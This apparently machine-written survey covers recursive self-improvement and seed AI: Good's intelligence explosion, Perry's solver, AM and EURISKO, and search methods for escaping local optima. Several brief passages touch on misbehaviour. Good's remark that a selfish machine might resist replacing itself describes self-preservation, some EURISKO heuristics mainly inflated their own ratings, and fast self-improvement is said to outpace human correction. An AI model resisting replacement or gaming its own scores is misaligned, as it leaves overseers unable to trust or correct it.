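# Recursive self-improvement and seed AI: whether a self-improving program can reach efficient algorithms in reasonable time

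## What a seed AI is and what it would mean for it to converge

A seed AI is a program built to improve its own design, starting from a modest level of ability. In the usual picture, each improvement makes the program a slightly better programmer, which helps it find the next improvement, and after enough rounds it far exceeds the people who wrote it. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement.

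The feedback is not guaranteed to continue. To find a better version of itself, a program has to search among possible programs, and the search can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though far better designs exist. The search can also be moving toward a better design but need longer than the age of the universe to reach it.

### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician Irving John Good wrote about the idea for more than a decade. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that machines would overtake us intellectually at about the point where a machine could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial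 Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a human baby and beyond, educating it, and then teaching it how it was built and asking it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Later writers mostly quote the short deduction that Good (1965) drew from this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The deduction makes a first step plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the later steps are or how long each one takes. If the first redesign raises some measure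 of ability by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

Good's deduction also starts from a machine that already outperforms every human. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described starting with less capable machines and having them work on improving their own ability to solve problems. He expected a "spiral of acceleration" past a certain threshold, and he thought a reliable "governor" to restrain it might be hard to perfect. The computer scientist R. Michael Perry quotes the passage in the magazine *Cryonics* (1999). Perry had the same idea in high school around 1965, and the self-improving program he later wrote to test it soon stalled.

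The term "seed AI" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It was a chapter title in the draft he announced to a mailing list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave a fuller account, defining a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to understand only small parts of itself. Its programmers would have to supply clear measures of performance for those parts, and for a long time they would do nearly all the improving. He also denied that self-improvement could produce intelligence from an unintelligent core, because the process needs some intelligence to start with.

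### Weak and strong self-improvement

Many processes improve at an increasing rate without being seed AIs. Yudkowsky distinguishes them by dividing a process into an improver and the store of material it works on. In biological evolution, the improver is natural selection and the store is the gene pool. New genes build on old ones, so a richer store opens up further possibilities, but selection itself works as it did before. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the store is knowledge. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brain has stayed essentially the same. Yudkowsky calls both processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the store directly increase the improver's intelligence.

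Self-improvement can be "strong" without being fast. Yudkowsky did not use the history of culture to set a minimum speed for a seed AI's early stages, because a seed AI begins with a very weak improver, whereas culture began with a powerful one. He also did not use it to set a maximum speed for the later stages.

Eric Baum, a computer scientist, doubted that this distinction was real, and Yudkowsky (2006) reproduces and answers his objection in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*. Baum argued that the top layer of an intelligent system may be very simple, like an auctioneer who just takes the highest bid. That layer could stay fixed forever, and adding better modules underneath would make the system just as powerful as one whose top layer improved. Culture already does something similar, since the axiomatic method is a human discovery that changed how people think. Yudkowsky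 replied that it doesn't matter which layer does the improving if the whole system can turn its intelligence on itself, and that people plainly cannot modify themselves very deeply, since they cannot, for example, make their neurons run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz by thinking.

Baum seems right that culture is not purely weak, since a person who has learned to reason from axioms is a better improver than one who has not. The remaining difference is one of depth, because a person can change methods and habits, while a program with access to its own code could in principle change everything.

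In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) draws slightly different distinctions. Self-modification changes a program without making it work better, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes a program but keeps its basic algorithm. Recursive self-improvement can replace the algorithm repeatedly, with each version better at producing the next. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. Perry's program and EURISKO, a program of about the same period that could alter its own rules of thumb, were early attempts.

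A system can change itself in several ways, which differ in how much of the improver they change. It can rewrite its code, for instance by replacing a sorting routine with a faster one. A neural network can also retrain its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. If it writes its own practice problems and trains on the solutions, its weights change, but the training procedure, which is also part of the improver, does not. Or the system can design a successor, with a new architecture and a new training run, and leave itself unchanged. In 1962, Good pointed out that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

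### A landscape with two peaks

However a system changes itself, the terms for describing where it might stop come from the study of search. The search space is the set of all programs or designs the search could consider. If each design has a score and we define which designs are one step apart, we can picture the search space as a landscape where better designs are higher. The simplest way to move through it is hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it only if the score rises, and repeating.

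Suppose there are only ten designs, standing in a row, and one step leads from a design to either of its neighbours.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 8 |

A search that starts at design 1 moves to design 2 because the score rises from 2 to 4, then to design 3, which scores 7. It stops there because design 4 scores 5 and design 2 is also worse. Design 3 is a local optimum, which means that no single allowed change improves it, although better designs exist. The search would have to accept worse designs, down to a score of 3 at design 5, before it could reach design 9, the best of the ten. A search that starts at design 6 climbs through designs 7 and 8 and ends at design 9. From design 5, both neighbours are improvements, so the outcome depends on which one the search tries first.

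Course slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) plot this shape as a curve, call it the foothill problem, and suggest a random walk or "more steps" as solutions. The second can be tried here, since design 3 is a dead end only if each step must lead to a neighbour. If the search can jump up to five places, it can go from design 3 straight to design 8, which scores 9, and from there to the top.

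Longer jumps, however, require many more tests. In a program 1,000 characters long, written in an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 99,000 ways to change one character and about 4.9 billion ways to change two. A practical search therefore relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that guide it without guaranteeing success. One simple heuristic is to carry on in the direction that last raised the score, which saves tests on a long slope but doesn't help at design 3. Minsky (1961), in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*, described searching a large space of attempted solutions as usually "enormously inefficient", and looked to methods such as pattern recognition to narrow the search.

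A seed AI adds a complication because the program searching the landscape is also the design being scored. Suppose that a design scoring below 7 can plan changes of only one place, while a design scoring 7 or more can plan changes of up to five. Climbing from design 1 to design 3 then enables the program to reach design 8. If the threshold were 8 instead of 7, the program would stay at design 3 permanently, even with the same landscape and starting point. Yudkowsky's ladder question is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next.

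### Whether a better design exists, whether the system can reach it, and how long that takes

Convergence here means approaching a best or near-best design. A process can settle down without converging in this sense. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it finds no further gains. The program has stopped changing, but we can't tell from this how close it is to the fastest program that would do the same job.

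People who ask whether a seed AI would converge on efficient algorithms are asking whether a much more efficient design exists, whether the system can reach it from its current design, and how long that would take.

Whether a high-scoring design exists depends only on the landscape. Design 9 scores 12 wherever the search begins. I. J. Good thought in 1962 that machine intelligence was unlikely to have a ceiling at an uninspired level. Yudkowsky argued that if basic limits on intelligence exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to lie at the human level, the first level at which anyone could raise the question. This is a reasonable argument that high-scoring designs exist, but it doesn't show how a search could reach them.

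Which designs an improver can reach also depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of the words are redundant. Giving a spare word to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also wreck existing proteins throughout the organism unless millions of matching changes happened simultaneously elsewhere in the genome. Evolution cannot make this change because it keeps only what helps immediately. An engineer who could plan all the edits together might be able to. An argument that evolution or simple hill climbing would get stuck therefore does not show that a system capable of planning would get stuck too.

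A search can be certain to succeed and still take too long to be useful. Perry's article in *Cryonics* gives the example of a theorem prover that generates random strings of text and passes each one to a checker that can recognise a correct proof. If a proof exists, the prover will eventually find it with probability one. But for a proof only 20 characters long, with 256 possible characters in each place, there are 256²⁰ possible strings, or roughly 10⁴⁸. At a trillion strings a second, the expected wait for that one proof is about three billion billion times the age of the universe, and interesting proofs are far longer.

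The same approach works in theory for self-improvement. A system could go through every possible string of source code up to some length and pick one that it can prove to be an improvement. Yampolskiy describes this method as guaranteed to find a superior program if one exists, but infeasible in practice. The search can't get stuck at a local optimum, because it doesn't proceed by incremental improvements. However, it can't rule out hopeless candidates without examining them, and a seed AI would need a way to do so.

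How long self-improvement takes matters most for catastrophic risk. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, connects this risk with an intelligence explosion. If self-improvement takes decades, people can study each version and correct any dangers they find before the next arrives. If it takes days, they may still be testing one version when a much more capable one is already running.

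## Two early self-improving programs and why they stopped

R. Michael Perry's program and EURISKO, both from around 1980, searched for improvements to their own methods. Perry's program improved for two or three rounds and then stopped. EURISKO ran for thousands of hours, and its fleet designs won a national war-gaming tournament twice, but its self-improvement also gradually stopped. People who examined the two programs have disagreed about why they stopped improving.

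### Perry's solver

Perry began the project in 1976 as a graduate student at the University of Colorado and wrote it up in his doctoral thesis, *Toward Self-Optimization of Machine Intelligence* (1984). He wanted a program that could work on many kinds of problem, so that finding a better problem solver could be one of them. In his article in *Cryonics*, he explains that a general theorem prover was unsuitable because a search for a proof either succeeds or fails, so it can take a great deal of effort and produce nothing. Perry wanted a search that would keep producing better answers for as long as it ran, which he called an optimizing sequence.

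Every problem he gave the program had four parts:

- a seed, the object from which the search starts
- a productions program, which generates new objects from the seed
- a termination program, which puts an object into finished form as a candidate solution
- an evaluator program, which gives each candidate a numerical score

In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. A candidate is a list of the cities in visiting order, and the evaluator scores it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for shorter tours. The productions program repeatedly offers the solver alternatives, and the solver uses its heuristics to pick one, so a solver with better heuristics should reach good tours in fewer steps. Perry thought of this as a kind of hill climbing in which the solver chooses each step.

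Perry set the solver to work on itself by using it as the seed. The candidates were now pieces of code in Lisp, a language well suited to programs that generate other programs. The evaluator was an "IQ" test, which gave each candidate solver a score between 0 and 1 for its average performance on a set of computer-generated problems. A longer test gave a more reliable score but left less time for trying other candidates. Perry could show that, with unlimited time for testing, the successive solvers would approach the best possible score. As with his random theorem prover, the guarantee put no limit on how long that would take.

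The main run lasted about 90 minutes on a VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, and produced a solver with a different mix of heuristics and a higher IQ score. Perry then made this solver the new seed and ran it on itself. After two or three rounds, the solver could not improve itself further in the time he allowed. By his own account, it was still very far from having any practical value.

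A higher IQ score might only mean that the solver had adapted to the test problems, so Perry compared an original solver with an improved one on a travelling salesman problem that was not in the test. Given the same number of steps, the improved solver usually found a shorter tour, so some of the improvement carried over to a new problem. But its steps were slower, and in machine time it was clearly better only when both solvers began with a naive starting heuristic rather than a more advanced one. Perry hoped that each round of improvement would help the next. That could happen only if a solver that did better on the test problems was also better, in real time, at the quite different problem of improving solvers.

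Perry says only that the solver found no improvement in the allotted time, which leaves it unclear why the process stopped. The programmer Hal Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, took it to be stuck at a local optimum, where no available step would improve it, but a longer search might have found a better version. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, though running the last round ten times as long would have helped somewhat. In 1999 Perry was planning to try again on his home computer, although by then he thought that this kind of bootstrapping has a built-in limit.

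Yudkowsky, replying to Finney on a mailing list, thought extra speed would just make Perry's program reach the same results sooner. He contrasted it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which played better when it ran faster. He was guessing, since he relied on Finney's short summary of the work.

### Why AM worked, and why it slowed down

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM explored elementary mathematics by defining new concepts, looking for examples of them and proposing conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. It began with 115 concepts, mainly from finite set theory, and about 250 heuristics (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*).

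Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and generalisations. Most slots were blank at first. AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as filling in examples of prime numbers, and gave each task a priority based on the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-priority task and applied the heuristics that seemed relevant. These could fill a slot, create a concept or add a task to the agenda.

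One of AM's heuristics was to loosen any condition that hardly anything satisfies. When AM tested random pairs of sets for equality, almost none passed, so it generalised the definition of equality. One result was "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers. Later AM grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three, and each number with three was the square of a number with exactly two. AM raised its interest ratings for the concepts involved, and the person watching renamed the numbers with two divisors "primes". In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

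Then progress slowed. AM never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, and never came close to the rational numbers. Its fixed set of heuristics became less effective as its concepts moved further from the ones it had started with. In 1979 Lenat concluded that AM's main deficiency was its lack of heuristics for creating and changing heuristics.

A few years later, in *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained AM's early success differently. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code and made many new concepts by editing that code. For example, the definition of a set of sets tests whether an object is a set and whether each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so the code for a common mathematical idea is often only a line or two long, and a small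 change to it often gives the code for another idea. In landscape terms, good designs were only a step or two apart. But the definitions grew as AM built on its own concepts, and once they were half a page long, the same small edits seldom gave anything useful.

### How EURISKO changed its heuristics

Lenat planned for EURISKO to treat heuristics as one more kind of concept, so that the methods that had found new mathematics would also find new heuristics. At first this failed badly because of how the heuristics were written. Each had a condition for when to use it and an action to take, and each of these two parts was a single block of Lisp, often more than a page long. Small changes to these blocks almost always produced useless rules, and often worse than useless ones.

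Lenat's remedy, which took about six years to develop, was to break up the blocks. Many rules printed something at the end, for example, so he moved that code into a separate slot for a final printing action. He did the same for other kinds of condition and action until no general-purpose slots for them remained. A heuristic was now a unit, a named record with dozens of possible slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the rule could be relevant, another a slower test of whether it was, and another the instructions for defining new concepts. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes again produced a high proportion of valuable rules.

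The editing operations were much the same as before, but the new representation changed which heuristics were one edit apart, so more good designs were near the search's starting points. EURISKO could also extend the representation, because each kind of slot had its own unit. EURISKO or Lenat added about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics the program found.

EURISKO had a separate agenda for each topic. It chose a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics to apply. After each task it recorded the time spent and the results. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could work on another. In an example Lenat describes, a rule labelled H12 had been useful many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a good record. So EURISKO changed an "and" to an "or" in H12's quick test of relevance. The new version passed the test much more often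 but was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, stayed in the system permanently.

This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since the program had learned something about how to change its own rules. But Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because it may require making and testing a dozen concepts.

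Changes to deeper parts of the program went worse. Lenat also let EURISKO modify its control procedure, the loop that selects topics, tasks and rules. He reports that its changes to this code always introduced bugs, which he attributes to the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and learning.

EURISKO had similar trouble with the rest of its code. Lisp has two tests of equality, and EURISKO correctly conjectured that the faster one, EQ, is a special case of the slower one, EQUAL. It then went through its own code, replacing one with the other. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually introduced a bug, and replacing EQ with EQUAL was usually useless, though a few of the changes improved the program. Lenat compared a large program to something in unstable equilibrium, which a random change is likely to upset. EURISKO succeeded at automatic programming only with functions that already had the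 form of units, with small pieces of code in well-defined slots, so in practice it could improve only the parts of itself that Lenat had prepared for it.

### What EURISKO achieved in eight domains

Lenat tried EURISKO in eight domains: naval fleet design, elementary mathematics, Lisp programming, simulated biological evolution, games in general, three-dimensional computer chips, the study of heuristics, and the choice of new kinds of slot. The most famous results came from Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships.

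Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. This fleet was close to what most human entrants brought, and to the one that the game's designers had calculated to be the best. EURISKO changed the fleet designs and simulated battles between the fleets. It compared each winner with the loser, wrote rules that would have favoured the winner, and used these rules to choose later changes. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it treated this as something like a local optimum and tried a very different fleet.

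By 1981 EURISKO had moved to a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical battle this fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed about 5 of the enemy's 20. After five exchanges the enemy had none left. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won in 1982. Many of the designs relied on loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99.

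Here a heuristic search did move from a design that experts thought was the best to a far stronger one, but it had help. The program used about 1,300 hours of computing time on Xerox workstations, and after every 12 hours or so Lenat removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. No one knows how far EURISKO would have got without his help.

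In chip design, EURISKO used about ten times as much computing time and found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting. In the simulation of evolution, mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress, while random mutation made almost none.

Mathematics is the best place to look for sustained self-improvement, because Lenat counted what EURISKO found there. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found the powerful ones, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Some of the heuristics EURISKO produced were also good mainly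 at raising their own ratings.

### Explanations of EURISKO's limits

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown explained the programs' results mainly by how they represented concepts. They argued that simple changes to a concept give good results when its form closely matches its meaning. AM had such a match by luck, thanks to Lisp, but Lenat had to engineer one for EURISKO. If they were right, EURISKO would be limited to fields where someone, or the program itself, had found a suitable representation.

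Kenneth Haase of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested his understanding of the two programs by rebuilding them. The prototype of his own program, Cyrano, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he called Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete. He argued that multiplication was only one small edit away from AM's starting concepts and listing a number's divisors was five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM's more important achievement was to define numbers, then primes, and use these concepts as the vocabulary for further search. Such a program changes its search space as it runs, and to keep going it needs new concepts that its own methods can work on.

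*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a second paper with the same main title, shows how one of AM's heuristics failed this requirement. AM could compare lists by whether they were equal or by whether they had the same length. The heuristic, CANONIZE, searched for a way to transform lists so that any two of the same length became equal, and found that replacing every element with the symbol T did this. Every three-element list then became T, T, T, and AM used these strings of Ts as its numbers. But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as adding, removing or reordering elements, and a string of identical Ts had no further structure for it to use. AM's most productive step therefore depended on a heuristic that could never work again on its own results, and AM used it only once.

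Haase's account is more specific than Lenat and Brown's because it identifies a point where AM's chain of discoveries broke. In 1987 Cyrano was still under development and had not got far enough to show whether repairing such breaks would keep a program making discoveries.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thought that no one had properly tested any of the explanations. *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich 1987) lists three that Lenat and his co-authors gave in turn: the heuristics, the representation, and a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space so dense with interesting mathematics that even a fairly crude search would have done well. He maintained, contrary to Lenat's account, that AM very rarely edited the code of its definitions. As evidence, he cited a program by Weimin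 Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operators by brute force. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other operations without altering the internal code of any concept.

Shen's results are good evidence that AM didn't need Lisp's particular format to find arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about EURISKO's heuristics. For those heuristics, Lenat applied similar editing operations first to large blocks of code and then to small slots, and he saw a marked improvement. This supports the view that representation mattered for changing heuristics, though it was not a controlled experiment, since he changed many other things over the same six years and judged the results himself. Dietterich and Lenat also agree that AM did well because good concepts lay close to the ones it already had.

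In 1999 Yudkowsky offered a simpler explanation of why both Perry's program and EURISKO stopped. He argued that a limited set of heuristics applies to a limited set of problems and can achieve only a limited set of improvements. Once the program has made them, it may work faster, but it can't improve in qualitatively new ways. He added that in both programs the thing doing the optimising was too similar to the thing it was optimising, and that both were too simple. Two days later he wrote that EURISKO had suffered from "eventual sterility" because its heuristics were a limited set modifying each other. He still thought it had kept going longer than any program before or since.

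The explanation fits Perry's program well, since the solver could only rearrange a small stock of tricks. EURISKO's set of heuristics was not limited in the same way, because the program could write heuristics that Lenat had not thought of and add new kinds of slot to write them in. The explanation therefore leaves open why the new heuristics did not lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. Haase's analysis suggests one reason, that the program's methods could not use some of their own products. If so, adding more heuristics would not have been enough unless they could also work on each other's results.

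### How far the results apply to other programs

Lenat did not think that computer speed was the main obstacle, although AM ran on a machine with 256k of core memory and the Lisp system occupied more than half of it, according to the thesis, which white-flame quotes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. He had used far more computing time than Perry, whose main run lasted no more than a few hours. Dietterich quotes a 1987 paper in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the ultimate limitation was not computing time, as they had expected, but the need for "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Lenat went on to build Cyc, a large store of common knowledge, which he originally meant to be an assistant to EURISKO.

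Perry's result is a counterexample to the idea that a program that can improve itself will keep doing so. His program changed a solver, tested it, kept the better version and used that version in the next round, but the gains still ran out. EURISKO's record shows that even a program that does well in several fields may be unable to make useful changes to most of its own code.

Neither program's failure shows that a more capable one would also stop. Finney warned against generalising from Perry's experiment, because the program had few tricks and was designed to start with very little ability. EURISKO failed with its own code partly because it understood programming poorly. A program that could read the code, predict the effect of a change and repair its mistakes would not have that difficulty, though it might have others. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often self-improving programs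 stall, and Lenat's regular interventions make EURISKO's results hard to interpret.

EURISKO can now be run without those interventions. For decades, no copy seemed to have survived. After Lenat's death, his files in a Stanford archive became accessible, and *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes how a programmer found the source code there in November 2023. seveno4 has since published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on modern computers with almost no changes. Someone could run it for far longer than Lenat could, remove nothing by hand, and see whether it still stops making discoveries.

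## Local optima: how a search gets stuck and how it gets out

In September 1999, Finney's post about Perry's program started a four-day argument on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human beings. They disagreed about whether a capable enough program could always escape a local optimum. None of them worked out how long escaping would take, although a short calculation gives much of the answer.

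### The debate of September 1999

People can easily see that a simple program is stuck, because they can think of strategies that it never tries. Finney pointed out that nobody can do this for a mind at least as capable as a human one, so such a mind could be stuck at a local optimum without anyone being able to tell. He suspected that people are as limited, in the grand scheme of things, as Perry's little Lisp programs. A self-improving AI would keep improving only if, at each local optimum, it was already smart enough to find a way to another region, and he knew of no way to judge how likely that was.

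Matt Gingell doubted that there is a general way to keep a search from getting stuck, because a landscape can have any shape and any hill climber can get stuck. The perceptron, an early kind of neural network, has no false peaks, but he attributed this to how few things a perceptron can do. Knowledge about a particular landscape helps. A program could try to gain that knowledge from its earlier searches, but this learning is also a search, probably another hill climb, and can get stuck. Gingell suggested combining the two levels of search, for example by having each program in an evolving population carry the instructions for its own mutation.

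Yudkowsky replied that a system unable to recognise a local optimum and think its way out probably lacks the basic abilities needed to understand its own design, so it could not succeed as a seed AI. This sets a requirement for a seed AI, but it doesn't show that any system could meet that requirement, or that a system that escaped one local optimum would escape the next.

A post from the following day, whose author's name is missing from the archived copy, added that a seed AI needs a way past local optima that works in a reasonable time, because even a provably optimal search is useless if it is infinitely slow. The writer expected barriers at many levels. Someone with an IQ of 50 could not improve such a program, someone of ordinary intelligence might not be able to either, and nobody can know whether an AI twice as intelligent as a human could see how to make one three times as intelligent.

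### How long it takes to cross a valley

A valley is a stretch of worse designs between a local optimum and something better. Suppose that crossing it takes w changes made together, because any smaller set of them lowers the score. If a random trial includes each of these changes with probability p, independently of the others, it includes all of them with probability pʷ. The expected wait is therefore 1/pʷ, or p⁻ʷ, trials. With p = 1/1000 and 1,000 trials a second, the waits are:

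| Changes needed together (w) | Expected trials | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 2 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 32 years |
| 5 | 1,000 trillion | 32,000 years |

If each of four changes raised the score by itself, the search could keep each one as soon as it turned up, in any order. Finding all four would take about 2,100 trials, or two seconds, instead of 32 years.

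Better guesses help far more than faster hardware. A machine 1,000 times as fast can manage only one more simultaneous change in the same time. But if the program understood its design well enough to raise p from 1/1000 to 1/10, four changes would take 10,000 trials, or ten seconds. Yudkowsky is in effect betting that a seed AI's understanding would keep p high. The anonymous writer worries that p could fall as the design grew harder to understand, and that even a narrow valley would then take too long to cross.

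The formula applies when there is only one good design on the far side. With 1,000 equally accessible ones, the 32-year wait would shrink to 12 days. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) analyses landscapes of this kind, where the number of better designs beyond the valley grows with the length of the program, and finds much shorter waits. So we can't tell from a valley's width alone whether a search will cross it.

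### A local optimum depends on the allowed moves

Whether there is a valley depends on which designs are one step apart. Suppose a program stores a setting from 0 to 15 as four binary digits, the best value is 8, and the score falls with distance from 8. The search flips one digit at a time. From 7 (0111), it can reach 6, 5, 3 or 15, which are all further from 8, so 7 is a local optimum. Getting to 8 (1000) means flipping all four digits at once.

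Now suppose the program stores the same numbers in Gray code, which writes numbers in binary so that consecutive numbers always differ by one digit. In Gray code, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so the program can get from 7 to 8 with a single flip. This removes the local optimum, although the settings and their scores haven't changed. Lenat did something similar for EURISKO when he broke its heuristics into small slots.

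Another way to remove a local optimum is to add a new kind of move, such as "add one" in the binary example. This can't create new local optima, because a local optimum has to beat every design the search can reach from it in one step, and a new move only adds to those designs. But each new move also means more designs to test, and a search that could jump to any program in one step would amount to the exhaustive search that Yampolskiy called infeasible.

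In the 1999 debate, Yudkowsky described modifying a mind one subsection at a time, and the anonymous writer objected that this would restrict the options. The objection has some merit. Suppose one module writes data in a format that another module reads, and a new format would be faster. Changing either module alone breaks the program. A system that must test and keep each edit separately would have to accept a broken program before reaching the faster one, while a system that can plan both edits as one change would not.

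Experiments with AI agents that do machine-learning research suggest that the moves available to an agent often matter more than the rule for choosing among them. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that when an agent had a fixed set of moves, such as "draft a solution" and "improve a solution", more advanced search methods did not do significantly better than greedy ones. In *FML-bench* (2026), which covers 18 research tasks, the simplest greedy hill climber matched an agent that searches a branching tree of alternatives, and both did much better than four other agents. Greedy search might also do well because these tasks have few troublesome local optima, or because the runs end before reaching one.

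### Methods of escape and what each one assumes

The simplest remedy is to start again somewhere else. In the landscape of ten designs described earlier, a hill climb from a random starting point reaches design 9, the best one, a little over half the time, so two attempts are usually enough. Restarting works well only if a fair share of starting points lead to a good peak. That is unlikely for whole programs, because a random string of characters almost never runs. A seed AI that restarted from scratch would also lose the abilities it was using to search.

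A search can instead accept some losses. The Metropolis algorithm always accepts a change that doesn't lower the score, and accepts one that lowers it by δ with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature. Getting from design 3 to design 5 takes two steps that each lose 2 points. At a temperature of 2, the algorithm accepts each step it tries with probability 0.37, and both with probability 0.14. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of accepting both is about 1 in 3,000. But a high temperature also makes the search more likely to leave the best design after reaching it. Simulated annealing therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

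Accepting losses relies on the valley being shallow and on the search tending to carry on, rather than turn back, once it is there. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, studied landscapes where the search has to accept only one loss, which should suit the method. For example, a string of 100 binary digits might be scored by its number of ones, minus a few points if it has more than 96. A search at 96 ones has to accept the drop in score at 97 and then climb to 100. But at 97 ones, 97 of the 100 possible flips lead back to 96, where the score is higher, and only 3 lead onward. Even at the best possible temperature, the Metropolis algorithm was slower on most such landscapes than a simple search that never accepts a loss but sometimes flips several digits at once.

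The Metropolis algorithm can also be faster than searches that never accept a worse solution. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) analyses a landscape with many local optima, each only two bit flips from a better solution. On this landscape, Metropolis is faster by a factor of roughly the length of the bit string.

Larger steps rely on the valley being narrow, or on there being many good designs beyond it. Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, worked out how much they help when exactly one set of m flips in a string of n digits leads out. For n = 100 and m = 4, a search that averages one flip per trial needs about 260 million trials, while one that averages four needs about 20 million. Since m isn't known beforehand, Rajabi and Witt had the search count its failures and take larger steps after a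 long enough run of them. The wait still grows roughly as (en/m)ᵐ, where e is about 2.718, so crossing a wide valley still takes too long. *Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search* (2021) describes a landscape where a search that flips an exact number of digits, and raises that number by a similar rule, takes exponential time, although ordinary random mutation reaches the top quickly.

In the 1999 debate, Rik van Riel suggested running a population of searches. The searches at good points would multiply, the worst would disappear, and a tenth of the population would change at random. Gingell answered that he had tried this with one or two thousand simulated organisms, and that a herd of parallel searches "most certainly can get stuck". Copying the best members tends to fill the population with close relatives, which then sit on the same peak. A population helps only while its members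 stay different, and some methods deliberately preserve those differences.

The search can also climb a different score for a while. In the landscape of ten designs, adding a bonus of 3 points for each place to the right makes the scores rise all the way from design 1 to design 9. But someone has to know that the better designs lie to the right and how large the bonus should be. With a bonus of 5 points per place, design 10 becomes the highest, although its real score is only 8.

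All these methods have worked in practice, but Doerr and colleagues write that researchers still largely lack a rigorous understanding of when to use each one.

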